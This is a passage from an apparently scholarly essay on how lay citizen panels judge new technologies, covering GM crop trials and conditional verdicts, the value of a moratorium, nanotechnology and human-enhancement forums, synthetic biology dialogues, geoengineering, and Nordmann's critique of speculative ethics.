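With 20 pairs and the 5% threshold, the researchers would miss the decline 58% of the time, and could then truthfully report that they had found no harm. A looser threshold would detect the decline more often but would also wrongly flag more harmless crops. A trial five times as large would detect it more often without raising more false alarms, but would cost more. Statisticians can calculate these trade-offs, but the calculations don't determine which one to accept.

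The choice of comparison also matters. In British farm trials that reported in 2003, fields of herbicide-tolerant GM maize had more wildlife than conventional ones. But farmers had treated most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban. A later analysis found that the ban would probably reduce the GM maize's advantage without removing it.

The panel's question therefore contains several others.

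| Question | Kind |
|---|---|
| Did butterfly numbers differ between the paired fields? | Factual |
| Will ordinary farmers follow the planting rules used in the trial? | Factual, and farmers may know best |
| Is less spraying worth a small chance of losing butterflies? | Value choice |
| Who should pay if the maize contaminates an organic crop? | Value choice |
| Why count butterflies and not soil fungi? | Value choice hidden in the design |
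| Why stop after three years, when some harms build up slowly? | Value choice hidden in the design |
| How large a decline should the trial be able to detect, and how reliably? | Value choice hidden in the design |

Each view would lead an organiser to recruit different people and ask them something different.

| View | Whom to recruit | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A cross-section of citizens | How much wildlife would you give up for cheaper maize or less spraying? |
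| Wynne | Maize growers and beekeepers, alongside scientists | Does the trial resemble what happens on real farms? |
| Critics of hidden value choices | Citizens, before the trial starts | Which harms should it measure, and which mistake would be worse? |
| Collins and Evans | People with relevant experience for the technical questions, any citizen for the political ones | Is the evidence sound? Separately, what should we do about it? |
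| Evans and Plows | Citizens with no strong views or specialist knowledge | Given what the experts know and dispute, should we release the crop? |

These approaches are compatible if the organiser convenes the panel twice. Before the trial, citizens could say which losses matter to them and how large a loss they would tolerate, while growers and beekeepers help scientists plan the fieldwork. Afterwards, the citizens could judge the result, knowing what the trial could detect. This would cost more and take at least three years, and some panelists would drop out. A panel that meets only after the trial can still ask how large a decline the researchers could have missed.

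One of the value choices may already be fixed by law. Evans and Plows note that, at the time of *GM Nation?*, legislation allowed the British government to ban commercial growing of a GM crop only on scientific evidence. Under that rule, an inconclusive trial counted in favour of release, and a panel that rejected the maize because nobody needed it would have given ministers no legal ground for a ban.

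## Yes with conditions, not yet, and keep watching

At the French citizens' conference of June 1998, the lay panel questioned 27 experts, wrote for 20 hours and produced what many observers called a "yes but" on GM crops. Almost everyone with a stake in the conference had expected a verdict for or against, which companies feared and campaigners hoped would be a no (Marris and Joly, 1999, *Between Consensus and Citizens*). Earlier panels abroad had done much the same as the French one, because a lay panel typically sets out the conditions under which a technology should go ahead.

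Panels' recommendations fall into four groups, and one report often contains several of them.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance for some uses only | Denmark, 1992: gene technology in animals for a cancer treatment, but not for new pets |
| Acceptance with labelling or monitoring | Denmark, 2005: GM plants, with labels and strict control |
| Moratorium until something is known or done | France, 1998: part of the panel favoured one until its conditions were satisfied |
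| Refusal | Norway, 1996: no GM animals in food production |

### What the panels decided

The 1992 Danish panel on genetic manipulation in animal breeding judged the technology by its purpose. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of lay panels, reports in an essay for the Context Institute that the panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. Goodin and Dryzek (2006) note in *Deliberative Impacts* that the panel also deplored designing animals to suit the rigours of existing farming.

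A British citizens' jury on editing human embryos, which met in September 2022, also accepted only some uses. Its members were patients with inherited genetic conditions, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), an article by a campaigner against the technology, reports that the 21 jurors voted to ask the government to change the law to allow editing in specific cases under extremely strict rules. People with these conditions may weigh the risks differently from a cross-section of the public.

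Norway's first lay panel considered GM food in October 1996, when none was on sale there. The National Committees for Research Ethics' *Fast Salmon and Technoburgers* (1997) contains the panel's full report. The 16 members concluded that Norway had no need for GM food, because ordinary food was good enough and easy to get. They accepted that research might bring benefits but decided "for the time being to reserve our position". In case GM food came to Norway anyway, they asked for labels wherever possible, separate approval of each product and enough money for the inspectors.

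The panel rejected the use of antibiotic-resistance genes as markers, saying that alternatives existed. Researchers insert these genes to find the cells that have taken up a new gene. The panel also rejected GM animals in food production because it could not see that their current usefulness justified them. A more useful animal could therefore reopen the question, although some panelists' ethical objections might remain.

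The Danish citizens' jury of 2005 was more welcoming. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, most of the jury's 16 members liked the opportunities and financial potential of new GM plants and recommended growing them in Denmark. They wanted strict control, labels and a careful study of the effects on groundwater.

In January 2024, a German jury considered new genomic techniques, which edit a plant's genes without bringing in genes from a different species. The European Parliament was about to vote on a proposal to relax the rules for such plants. According to the University of Bayreuth's *Citizen Jury on New Genomic Techniques* (2024), each statement in the report needed the votes of at least 18 of the 24 jurors (75%). The jury agreed on 18 recommendations.

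The jurors backed the European Commission's plan to require only registration for category 1 plants, those that conventional breeding could also have produced. For other edited plants, they wanted regulators to assess the risks and approve only those that brought an improvement, which the company would have to prove. They also wanted ingredient lists to mention the techniques separately, and they wanted no patents. They said that "no action is an action" and warned that delay could create new risks.

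The jury's recommendations on precaution are in tension. One is that the law must reflect the precautionary principle, and the next is that precaution should apply only when there is scientific evidence of a risk, though the usual reason for precaution is to act before the evidence is complete. Both statements reached 75%, perhaps because jurors with different views each got a sentence they wanted.

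The jury was also unusual. The organisers recruited it through a survey of Bavarian universities, which about 700 people completed, and nearly all the jurors were under 35. Their question to the jurors included "Under what conditions should they be used", which takes some use for granted. Similarly, the Dutch Rathenau Institute's *Editing under provision* asked focus groups which provisions they would need before such crops reached the European market. Questions like these invite conditional answers, so they may explain part of the pattern.

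### More cautious than their governments

*Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) compares panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, using consensus conferences where possible to keep the designs similar. The panels' recommendations were almost always more precautionary than the outlook common among governing elites, which Dryzek and colleagues call "Promethean", meaning that it puts great trust in technology and human ingenuity.

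A panel can be more precautionary without opposing a technology. The 1999 Australian panel recommended caution but neither a ban nor a moratorium, and the French panel accepted GM crops in principle.

Dryzek and colleagues attribute the gap to structural causes, and the French case suggests what some of these might be. In 1998 the European Commission was pressing the French government to ratify approvals of GM crops, and the government feared that the United States would complain to the World Trade Organization. The panelists faced neither pressure. Nobody would blame them if a biotechnology company invested elsewhere, but they would be eating the food. A minister who shared all their values could still have been less cautious.

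In the article, Denmark is an example of how the gap can narrow. Danish politics had taken up ecological modernisation, the idea that economic growth and environmental protection can support each other. Where elites think this way, a panel's caution is easier to accept, and its verdict can plausibly help make a policy legitimate.

The German jury of 2024 is a partial exception to the pattern. It agreed with the Commission on registration but was more cautious about labels, since the proposal required them on category 1 seed but not on the food.

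The finding may not hold for other technologies. Of the 19 consensus conferences that Marris and Joly count outside Denmark by the end of 1999, ten were about genetic modification in food and agriculture, and most of those took place soon after the BSE crisis. On energy, deliberation has made people more favorable toward a newer technology. In deliberative polls for eight Texas utilities between 1996 and 1998, customers were very willing to pay more for renewable power, and the companies began to include it in their plans.

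### When waiting is worth its cost

Caution can mean waiting, which has a cost of its own. Suppose that an irreversible technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 300. Adopting it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

A moratorium would cost 10 of the benefit, so a good outcome would bring only 90. If research during the moratorium reveals which case holds, society adopts the technology only in the good case, and waiting is worth

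0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72

If the research reveals nothing, the odds are the same as before and society has lost time. Adopting after the wait is then worth

0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12

The same moratorium therefore gains 52 if the research settles the question and loses 8 if it doesn't. Waiting can be worthwhile even when success is uncertain. If the research has a probability q of settling the question, waiting is worth 12 + 60q, which is more than 20 once q exceeds about 13%.

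Most research, like the butterfly trials in the maize example, gives an imperfect answer. The table applies the error rates of those three trial designs to this technology. It assumes that society waits for the trial and then adopts the technology unless the trial's results indicate harm.

| Trial | Chance of detecting real harm | Chance of a false alarm | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs of fields, 5% threshold | 42% | 5% | 34 |
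| 20 pairs of fields, 20% threshold | 74% | 20% | 42 |
| 100 pairs of fields, 5% threshold | 95% | 5% | 65 |

Even the weakest trial is better than adopting immediately. The looser threshold does better than the strict one in the small trial, because the loss from missing a real harm is 300, while the loss from rejecting a harmless technology is only 90.

Waiting is less attractive when the technology is urgently needed. If delay would lose more than 75% of the benefit, even perfect information isn't worth waiting for. The Norwegian and German panels differed partly on this point. The Norwegians were satisfied with the food they had and wrote that there was time to wait. The Germans thought that climate change left very little time to act, and hoped that edited plants would cope better with extreme weather.

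The Norwegian panel also asked scientists, in the meantime, to shift their attention from basic research to the effects of releasing GM organisms, and to study what happens in the body when people eat GM food. But it didn't say which findings would end the wait.

Nobody can give a panel reliable probabilities for a technology that is really new. Panelists can still ask what researchers will study during a moratorium, who will fund the research, when the results are due and which result would change the decision. If nobody can answer, the moratorium is probably like the one worth 12.

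### Watching instead of waiting

The calculation changes if society can withdraw the technology. Suppose that inspectors would notice the harm early and stop it after a loss of 30 instead of 300. Adopting now is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74

This is slightly more than the 72 from the best possible moratorium, so acceptance with monitoring would be the better verdict, provided withdrawal is possible. A shop can take a soup off its shelves, but the Norwegian panel gathered from its experts that nobody could stop released plants or animals, such as salmon, from spreading or cross-breeding. Monitoring could therefore be enough for the soup but not for the salmon.

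Monitoring also needs someone to check, a set threshold for acting, and the power to stop. If each of these works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work together only 73% of the time. The loss is 300 again if any of them fails, and allowing for that risk makes adopting now worth about 59. That is still better than the 20 from adopting without monitoring, but worse than a moratorium that settles the question.

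Whoever monitors a technology needs money and access to information. The Norwegian panel asked for that money. In France, a "biovigilance" committee was supposed to track the effects of commercial GM crops, but farmers grew almost none. GM plants were also growing in field trials, but outsiders could not easily check those because the authorities severely restricted information about them, including their exact locations.

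Panels seldom specify a trigger. The Danish jury of 2005 wanted a careful examination of the effects on groundwater, which leaves open how much contamination would be too much. It also set the condition that GM plants grown for industrial use must not pollute more than traditional production. That condition was better because inspectors can measure compliance once somebody has decided which pollutants to count.

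The power to stop may belong to a regulator, a minister or a court. The Norwegian panel wanted the country to be ready to use its veto against imports of GM products. It also pointed to a section of Norway's Gene Technology Act that makes whoever releases a GM organism liable for damage, even without fault. Liability gives a company a reason to stop in time, but the company can go bankrupt, and compensation cannot restore a lost wild salmon population. The German jury's 18 recommendations cover how plants get onto the market but not how to remove them if something goes wrong.

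The American approval of StarLink maize had a clear condition and a regulator able to enforce it, but the checking was too weak.

### What became of the conditions

The French follow-up is the best documented. Marris and Joly traced what had happened to the panel's requests by late 1999, about a year and a half after the conference.

| What the panel asked for | What had happened by late 1999 |
|---|---|
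| Reliable labelling, with GM and other products kept apart along the food chain | The government promised a tracing system and commissioned studies, but had not set it up |
| Representatives of society in the regulatory system | The expert committee had a wider range of scientists, but there was no major reform to include the public |
| New laws on liability for later harm | Not among the decisions the government announced in July 1998 |
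| More public research on ecological risks | Substantial new money, including for effects that regulators had previously thought acceptable or irrelevant |
| No antibiotic marker genes | The government chose to consider each case separately and called the risk minor |

The government also announced a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape that might cross with other species. But its policy was essentially the one it had announced in November 1997, before the panel existed. Marris and Joly conclude that the conference gave extra legitimacy to a policy that some in the government had disputed.

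Some conditions took longer to meet. In June 1999 France helped bring about a freeze on new GM approvals across the European Union, arguing among other things that labelling and tracing rules were inadequate. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and approved a GM maize again in May 2004. So the panel's first condition was largely met, but six years late and by an institution the panel had not addressed. The panel deserves little of the credit, because the freeze had many other causes.

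The British government responded to the *GM Nation?* debate of 2003 by promising to assess each crop separately and to follow the precautionary principle, both of which it was already doing. It also promised further action on labelling and on keeping GM and conventional crops apart. Goodin and Dryzek still credit the debate with some effect, because the government had wanted to move policy in favour of GM crops and failed.

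Companies sometimes respond to panels without any legal duty. After the 1992 Danish panel, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk decided to concentrate on research that was more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe illnesses. This matches the panel's distinction between medicine and farming, though the company may also have expected medicine to pay better. Sclove says the panel influenced later legislation too, but he doesn't name a law.

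The German jury's requests were less successful. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to require labels on category 1 seed but not on food, and did not ban patents. According to Participedia, it is unclear what policymakers did with the 2005 Danish jury's recommendations.

These few cases don't show how often governments meet a panel's conditions. The work of organisers and panelists usually ends with the report. After a German citizens' assembly on nutrition ended in January 2024, researchers proposed that its scientific advisory board and selected citizens check after one to two years whether its measures had been carried out, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Technology panels could do the same at little cost by bringing back a few members for a day with the right to question the ministry.

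### Are conditions a way of not deciding?

A sceptic could say that panels attach conditions because they can't agree. A supporter of GM crops can sign "yes, under strict control" because it allows the crops, while an opponent can sign it because it restricts them. The decision then goes back to the officials who asked for advice.

The French case partly supports the sceptic. Part of the panel had written that a moratorium would be advisable "until these conditions are satisfied". Anti-GM activists often quoted the call for a moratorium but left out the conditions. Senior civil servants felt that the panel had backed the government's existing policy, and companies were relieved that it had not taken a stronger line.

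But some conditions do decide something. Any laboratory can test whether a plant contains an antibiotic marker gene, so the French panel made a real decision when it asked for none, and the government had to accept or reject the request. The government rejected it and gave a reason. "Strict control" and "transparency" are much easier to promise, because nobody can show that a government has failed to deliver them. A panel that writes precise conditions therefore risks more refusals, but it also learns whether the government agrees with it.

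The sceptic's complaint is fairest when a panel doesn't say what should happen while its conditions are unmet. "Yes, if there are labels" and "no, until there are labels" set the same condition, but the first lets a company keep selling the food while officials argue about the label. The second bars sales until they finish, which gives the company a reason to help them. Most of the French panel did not choose between the two, and a month later the government authorised two more kinds of GM maize before it had a tracing system. A panel can avoid this by setting a deadline and saying what happens if it is missed, such as an end to sales if there is no labelling system within two years.

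## Judging technologies that do not yet exist

The French panel of 1998 could attach conditions to maize that American farmers were already growing. Ten years later, NCTF panelists had to judge a brain chip that feeds its owner information overnight. No such chip existed, so nobody could show them one, introduce them to a user or tell them how often it failed. Panelists in this position have to rely on invented scenarios, comparisons with older technologies, and familiar stories about people who tamper with nature or lose control of what they made.

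### Analogies and old stories

An analogy lets panelists use evidence from an existing technology, but whoever chooses the analogy can influence their judgment. In a British survey experiment in 2014, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found that people who read a description of ways to alter the climate that used natural comparisons, such as "artificial trees" for machines that capture carbon dioxide, supported the idea more than people who read a technical description.

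Scientists can also test a good analogy. Critics of nanotechnology compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos, since both are thin, durable fibres. In 2008 researchers injected nanotubes into mice and found that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. A panelist who had heard the comparison could have asked how long the fibres in a product were.

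Stories about future technologies are hard to test. Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* describes early nanotechnology as existing largely as visions of promise and abundance. In the European DEEPEN project, on which he worked, members of the public responded to such visions with much older stories, including Pandora's box, being careful what you wish for, and messing with nature.

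The story of Pandora's box raises the sensible question of whether anyone could recall a new particle after its release, though it isn't evidence that the particle will escape control. The phrase "messing with nature" is more ambiguous. One person may mean that natural systems are too complicated to alter safely, and another that some alterations are wrong even if they work. A facilitator can find out which by asking whether the person would still object if the technology were safe.

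Hamlett and colleagues report that the share of NCTF panelists who wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39% to 53%. Organisers sometimes expect the opposite, that talk of nature will fade as people learn more.

### Six invented products

The NCTF's background document included six short fictional scenes from NanoFutures, a project at Arizona State University. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes the project as developing plausible visions of the future, finding out which ones the public prefers and using those preferences to refine the visions.

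The scenes covered lab-grown organs, the brain chip, a system that tracks people through DNA in sewage, a home device that detects disease, a prison without bars and an artificial eye. Several read like advertisements, including the one for the artificial eye, which comes from a company called Penetrode, restores sight to the blind, adds night vision and zoom, and changes colour to suit the customer.

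Panelists read that nanoscale researchers had checked the scenes for technical plausibility. To recruit these reviewers, the team tried a mass mailing to scientists at the university and delivered the scenes by hand before it managed to hold one group session. Such a review can establish whether a device is technically conceivable, but not whether anyone would buy it, insure it or allow it.

The questionnaires then asked about five applications, before and after the forum. Cobb reports the answers of at least 73 people.

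| Imagined application | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |
| Brain enhancements that deliver information during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Bionic eyes with extreme magnification | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
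| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |

The changes for the two brain technologies and the bionic eyes were statistically significant. The share who neither supported nor opposed brain-to-brain implants hardly changed (39% before, 38% after), so opposition grew by about as much as support fell. For bionic eyes, that share fell from 54% to 35% while support held almost steady, which suggests that many people who had started without a view came to oppose them. These are net figures, so individuals may have moved in both directions.

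The panelists' average support for government spending on enhancement research also fell, from 7.3 to 6.3 on a scale from 1 (dramatically less spending) to 11 (dramatically more). Five of the six panels recommended that funders put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people, which fits the answers in the table.

The questions did not closely match the scenes. No scene described brain-to-brain communication, and the question about bionic eyes mentioned magnification but not blindness. Someone who wanted the artificial eye for blind people could therefore still have opposed the bionic eyes described in the questionnaire.

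The way the scenes were written may also have affected opinions. Owners of the brain chip can no longer sleep without a cage around the head, and prisoners who go too far receive a fatal dose of narcotics. The disease detector takes blood painlessly, warns of cancer before a tumour develops, and has no drawbacks. But opposition to bionic eyes also rose, even though that scene mentions little worse than surgery and two weeks of training, so the stated drawbacks can't fully explain the results.

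The disease scene omits false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people use the detector for a disease that one in 1,000 of them has, and it catches 90% of cases but also wrongly alarms 1% of healthy users. It would alert 90 sick people and 999 healthy ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Panelists might still have wanted the device after seeing those figures, but we can't infer that from the 89% support, because the scene gave them no reason to hesitate.

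### Rising doubt and rising support in one questionnaire

Two NCTF results about risks and benefits seem to contradict each other. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks fell from 82% to 66%. North Carolina State University's announcement, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, focused on this result. But on a second question, the share who said that benefits would exceed risks doubled from 23% to 46%. Cobb took this rise as a sign that hearing about a technology's risks does not inevitably turn people against it.

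The second question let people say that they had no opinion, and the share who did so fell from 55% to 3%. Support "doubled" because people who had no opinion formed one. The number expecting greater benefits grew from about 20 out of 85 to 31 out of 68, and the number expecting greater risks grew from about 5 to 19. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting greater benefits fell from 51% to 47%, while the share expecting greater risks rose from 13% to 29%.

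The 82% is harder to interpret because Hamlett and colleagues do not print the question. If the figure covers every panelist, at least 37% of them said both that they were somewhat certain benefits would win and that they had no opinion on the matter. It may instead cover only panelists who expressed a view. Hamlett and colleagues calculated at least one other figure that way. They report that 74% of panelists initially wanted insurers to pay for enhancements. Cobb, who counts the unsure, gives 40%, but leaving them out raises that figure to 74%.

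If they did the same here, the 82% describes the minority who arrived with opinions and the 66% describes nearly everybody, so part of the fall would come from comparing different groups of people. The two results are compatible either way, because panelists judged which side was larger in one question and how certain they were about it in the other. By the end, more people had a view, and a larger share of those views was unfavourable.

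The share of participants with at least some worry about these technologies rose from 65% to 80%, while 98% were hopeful both before and after.

### Nanotechnology in California, Cardiff and Halifax

Human enhancement is an unusually alarming use of nanotechnology, and groups that considered other uses were more favourable. *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States with Britain. According to UC Santa Barbara, which led the American side, the researchers held four workshops on energy and health applications at the same time in Santa Barbara and Cardiff.

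The researchers expected the two countries to differ because of their different histories of regulating risk, but found that the application mattered much more than the country. Participants in both places viewed energy uses considerably more favourably than uses in health and human enhancement, and talked more about benefits than risks. *Cross-national comparative communication and deliberation about the risks of nanotechnologies*, a later chapter on these workshops, also emphasises the type of application. The workshops lasted only half a day, and because there were only four, one persuasive participant could have affected the comparison. Still, organisers have good reason to ask about particular uses, because an opinion on "nanotechnology" may be an opinion on solar panels or brain implants.

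NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury in West Yorkshire in 2005, had more time. Jurors spent six weeks on a subject they chose themselves, young people and exclusion, and another six on nanotechnology. *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* (2008) says the funders and organisers chose the second subject. Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver from Halifax, told a meeting in London that "nano" had meant nothing to him at first, but that the jurors "unpacked a lot of it" by questioning witnesses, openDemocracy reported.

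Four NanoJury UK jurors each presented one provisional recommendation. The *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005) lists them as health technologies without discrimination, effective communication, technology that brings jobs, and proper regulation of nanoparticles. The jury also wanted labels and safety tests but did not endorse a ban. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon concluded that scientists and businesses need not fear that public engagement will produce only complaints about risk.

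Of those four recommendations, only the one on nanoparticles is specific to nanotechnology. The others would suit almost any new industry, which is understandable when jurors have few products to examine. According to the campaign group Greenpeace, one of the jury's sponsors, the jurors asked for further juries as nanotechnology developed, at times chosen by a group that included non-experts. This was sensible, because a later jury could have judged an actual sunscreen or solar cell instead of setting general criteria.

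### Five questions for synthetic biologists

Synthetic biology aims to design and build biological parts and organisms, such as microbes that produce fuel. Two British public research funders, BBSRC (biotechnology and biology) and EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences), organised a public dialogue about it in 2009–2010. The research firm TNS-BMRB ran three rounds of workshops in four places, with about 160 members of the public. BBSRC's *Synthetic biology dialogue* (2010), the final evaluation, also records 41 stakeholder interviews and a further workshop for eight participants, two from each place.

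Participants were enthusiastic about possible uses but worried about control, misuse, harm to health or the environment, and who would benefit. They wanted scientists to answer five questions, which TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* sets out:

- What is the purpose?
- Why do you want to do it?
- What are you going to gain from it?
- What else is it going to do?
- How do you know you are right?

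A researcher can answer most of these questions before any product exists, so they are well suited to a technology at this stage. She can already describe her purpose, her funding and her reasons for confidence. Only "What else is it going to do?" requires a forecast, and even there she can explain which side effects she has looked for. A panel would still need independent experts to judge whether her answers were candid.

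Participants' remarks about nature are weaker evidence of what the public would raise unprompted. In the introduction to an interim evaluation, BBSRC (2010) already listed "messing with nature" and "playing God" among the questions about the field. If facilitators had the same phrases in mind, they may have introduced them or listened for them.

The chief executives of the two councils discussed the results in October 2010, and BBSRC and EPSRC (2010) replied in a joint letter with five categories of action. According to a later review, reported by Nanowerk, the councils had committed to helping researchers consider their motivations, and the dialogue had informed their contributions to the government's plan for synthetic biology. Asking scientists to reflect on their motives is a modest change, but it responds to what the participants asked.

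### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, by taking carbon dioxide out of the air or reflecting sunlight back into space. Nobody has deliberately reflected enough sunlight to cool the planet measurably, and a full-scale test would be hard to distinguish from deployment.

In 2010, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council commissioned *Experiment Earth?*, a dialogue on geoengineering that included workshops in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall. Participants generally preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight. They particularly liked planting forests, which seemed natural to them, and wanted any geoengineering to accompany cuts in emissions.

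The next exercise dealt with a real proposal. Researchers on a British project called SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground, to test whether a much longer hose could one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) held workshops on the plan in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the particles.

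Someone can reasonably hold both opinions. Spraying a little water harms nobody, and the results might show that the method doesn't work. But research can make deployment more likely by creating expertise, patents and careers that depend on it. A panel that accepts the test could therefore say who must approve the next step, as in the conditional verdicts on GM crops.

Macnaghten and Szerszynski (2013) heard more scepticism in British focus groups that discussed the politics of reflecting sunlight. Participants would accept the technology only under certain conditions, including that scientists could predict its side effects and governments could control it democratically, and they doubted these conditions would be met. They came to see deployment as an experiment on the whole world. The two studies had different participants and asked about different things, so they don't show that discussing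 politics caused the scepticism. But a question about one balloon leaves out much of what people need to consider before deployment.

Rob Bellamy and colleagues used a method called deliberative mapping, in which citizens from Norfolk and a separate group of specialists scored geoengineering proposals against other responses to climate change, using criteria they helped choose. Both groups generally rated ways of cutting emissions above geoengineering. Without these other options to consider, people may accept geoengineering because the alternative seems to be doing nothing.

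### When "if" becomes "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues in *If and Then* that much discussion of future technologies is flawed because it starts with a mere possibility and ends by treating it as something people must prepare for. For example, someone might argue that if scientists could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read private thoughts, so society must decide how to protect mental privacy. By then, nobody is asking whether such a machine is likely, and, in Nordmann's words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

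One of Nordmann's examples is an extrapolation from the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, communication through these interfaces might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objects that a few early successes do not establish a law of growth, and that controlling a device by concentrating is very different from transmitting a thought.

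His second complaint is that people have limited attention, so worrying about remote possibilities leaves less time for present ones. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, point out that ethicists concentrated on mind-reading while deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease, could alter their moods and even personalities. They also criticize social scientists who show the public dramatic visions to get interesting responses. At the time of the NCTF, shops already sold hundreds of products containing nanomaterials, so its choice of topic also diverted attention from present concerns.

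Nordmann's third objection is that people who grow up with a technology will have different values from people who only imagine it, so judging it on their behalf is paternalistic. He raised this briefly in 2007 and argues it more fully in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. The argument goes too far if it means that nobody should consider future people at all, since they will presumably still want to avoid being poisoned. It is stronger for matters of taste and custom, such as whether an artificial eye is repulsive.

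A scenario also combines several guesses, a problem Nordmann calls "plausibility squared" in *(Im)Plausibility2*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that brain chips with an overnight data feed will exist and, if they do, a 30% chance that employers will expect workers to have one. The chance that both will happen is only 3%. Panelists can't tell from a vivid story about a worker who refuses the chip how unlikely that world is.

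The NCTF scenes have the fault Nordmann describes. In the one on engineered tissue, a shortage of transplant organs "is no longer a problem", as if the change had already happened. But the scenes were labelled as fiction and meant for reflection, and Nordmann does not object to public debate in which imagined technologies help a society think about itself. His criticism applies when organisers or journalists treat the panelists' reactions as guidance for a future they assume is coming.

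### What the defenders answer

The most common defence of discussing remote scenarios is that it serves as insurance. Nordmann and Rip quote a book on nanoethics whose editors hold that even remote scenarios deserve consideration if they would be very disruptive, because being unprepared would be worse than raising an irrelevant concern. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the other uses of the time. Which side is right depends on the case. One weekend on a remote danger could be worthwhile if early action would be easy and late action impossible, but a whole programme of such weekends would be harder to justify.

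Nordmann quotes an opposing warning from David Guston, one of the NCTF's organisers, that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help present injustices continue. For example, if only rich hospitals take part in early trials of an implant, companies may design it for rich patients. By the time the inequality is visible, it may be expensive to correct, which is the problem Collingridge described.

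Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends speculation because it can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, takes the criticism of speculation seriously and says that, if it is right, large parts of nanoethics are misguided. He would treat such work as philosophical exploration instead of applied ethics, which makes it less useful as advice but also less misleading.

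Nordmann's alternative is the most practical for an organiser. He would present an imagined world as a proposal to people living now, who can say whether they want it without predicting anything. A facilitator could ask whether public money should pay for research towards the brain chip, and what else that money could do, instead of asking how society should prepare for it. The synthetic biology participants' five questions already work this way, as did the SPICE workshops, where participants considered a test that researchers were about to carry out.

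Panelists still need forecasts under this approach. A panelist deciding whether to fund the brain chip has to know roughly how likely it is to work. But the organisers can openly ask experts for that estimate, along with their reasons and disagreements, instead of hiding it in a story.

### What happened afterwards

Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether lay panels judged future technologies well. The individual cases below are suggestive, but such cases are easy to pick with hindsight.

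| What people considered | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Disease detectors (NCTF, 2008) | The American company Theranos promised a wide range of tests from a few drops of blood. Its technology did not work as claimed, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud in 2022. |
| Bionic eyes (NCTF, 2008) | A retinal implant restored limited vision to blind people. Its maker stopped supporting it, leaving more than 350 users with obsolete devices. |
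| Brain implants (NCTF, 2008) | In 2023 two American teams reported that implants had let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. |
| Labels for nanomaterials (NanoJury UK, 2005) | The European Union required labels on cosmetics from 2013 and on food from 2014. |
| Microbes that make anti-malaria drugs (Synthetic Biology Dialogue, 2010) | The drug company Sanofi started production with engineered yeast in 2013, but soon stopped because the plant-based ingredient had become cheaper. |
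| The SPICE balloon test (2011) | The researchers cancelled it in 2012, citing a patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments. |

The NCTF panels look sensible on brain implants. They wanted treatment to come before enhancement, and the implants that now work are for people with serious disabilities. But companies had their own reasons to start with these patients, since regulators are more likely to approve a risky operation for someone who cannot speak. The implants also complicate Nordmann's example. The forecast for 2020 was too optimistic, given that ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, but progress was much faster than a sceptic might have guessed from five letters a minute. Nordmann was right about the difference between decoding attempts to speak, which the devices do, and reading private thoughts, which they don't.

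Theranos shows that wanting a product doesn't help people judge whether it works, not that the panelists were wrong to want early diagnosis. The retinal implant is more instructive because its users suffered from a danger unrelated to optics. The questionnaire's item on bionic eyes was about magnification, but a panelist who asked who would repair the eye in ten years would have come closer to the problem.

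Sanofi's yeast did not provide the secure supply of cheap medicine that some people had hoped for, nor did it put farmers who grow the plant out of business. BBSRC (2010) had used microbe-made anti-malaria drugs as an example of what the field could do, and the science did work. But the outcome depended on the price of the crop, which neither scientists nor lay participants were likely to foresee.

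The SPICE participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but it was cancelled for reasons outside the question they had considered. The issue returned in 2025, when ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for several small outdoor experiments related to cooling the climate.

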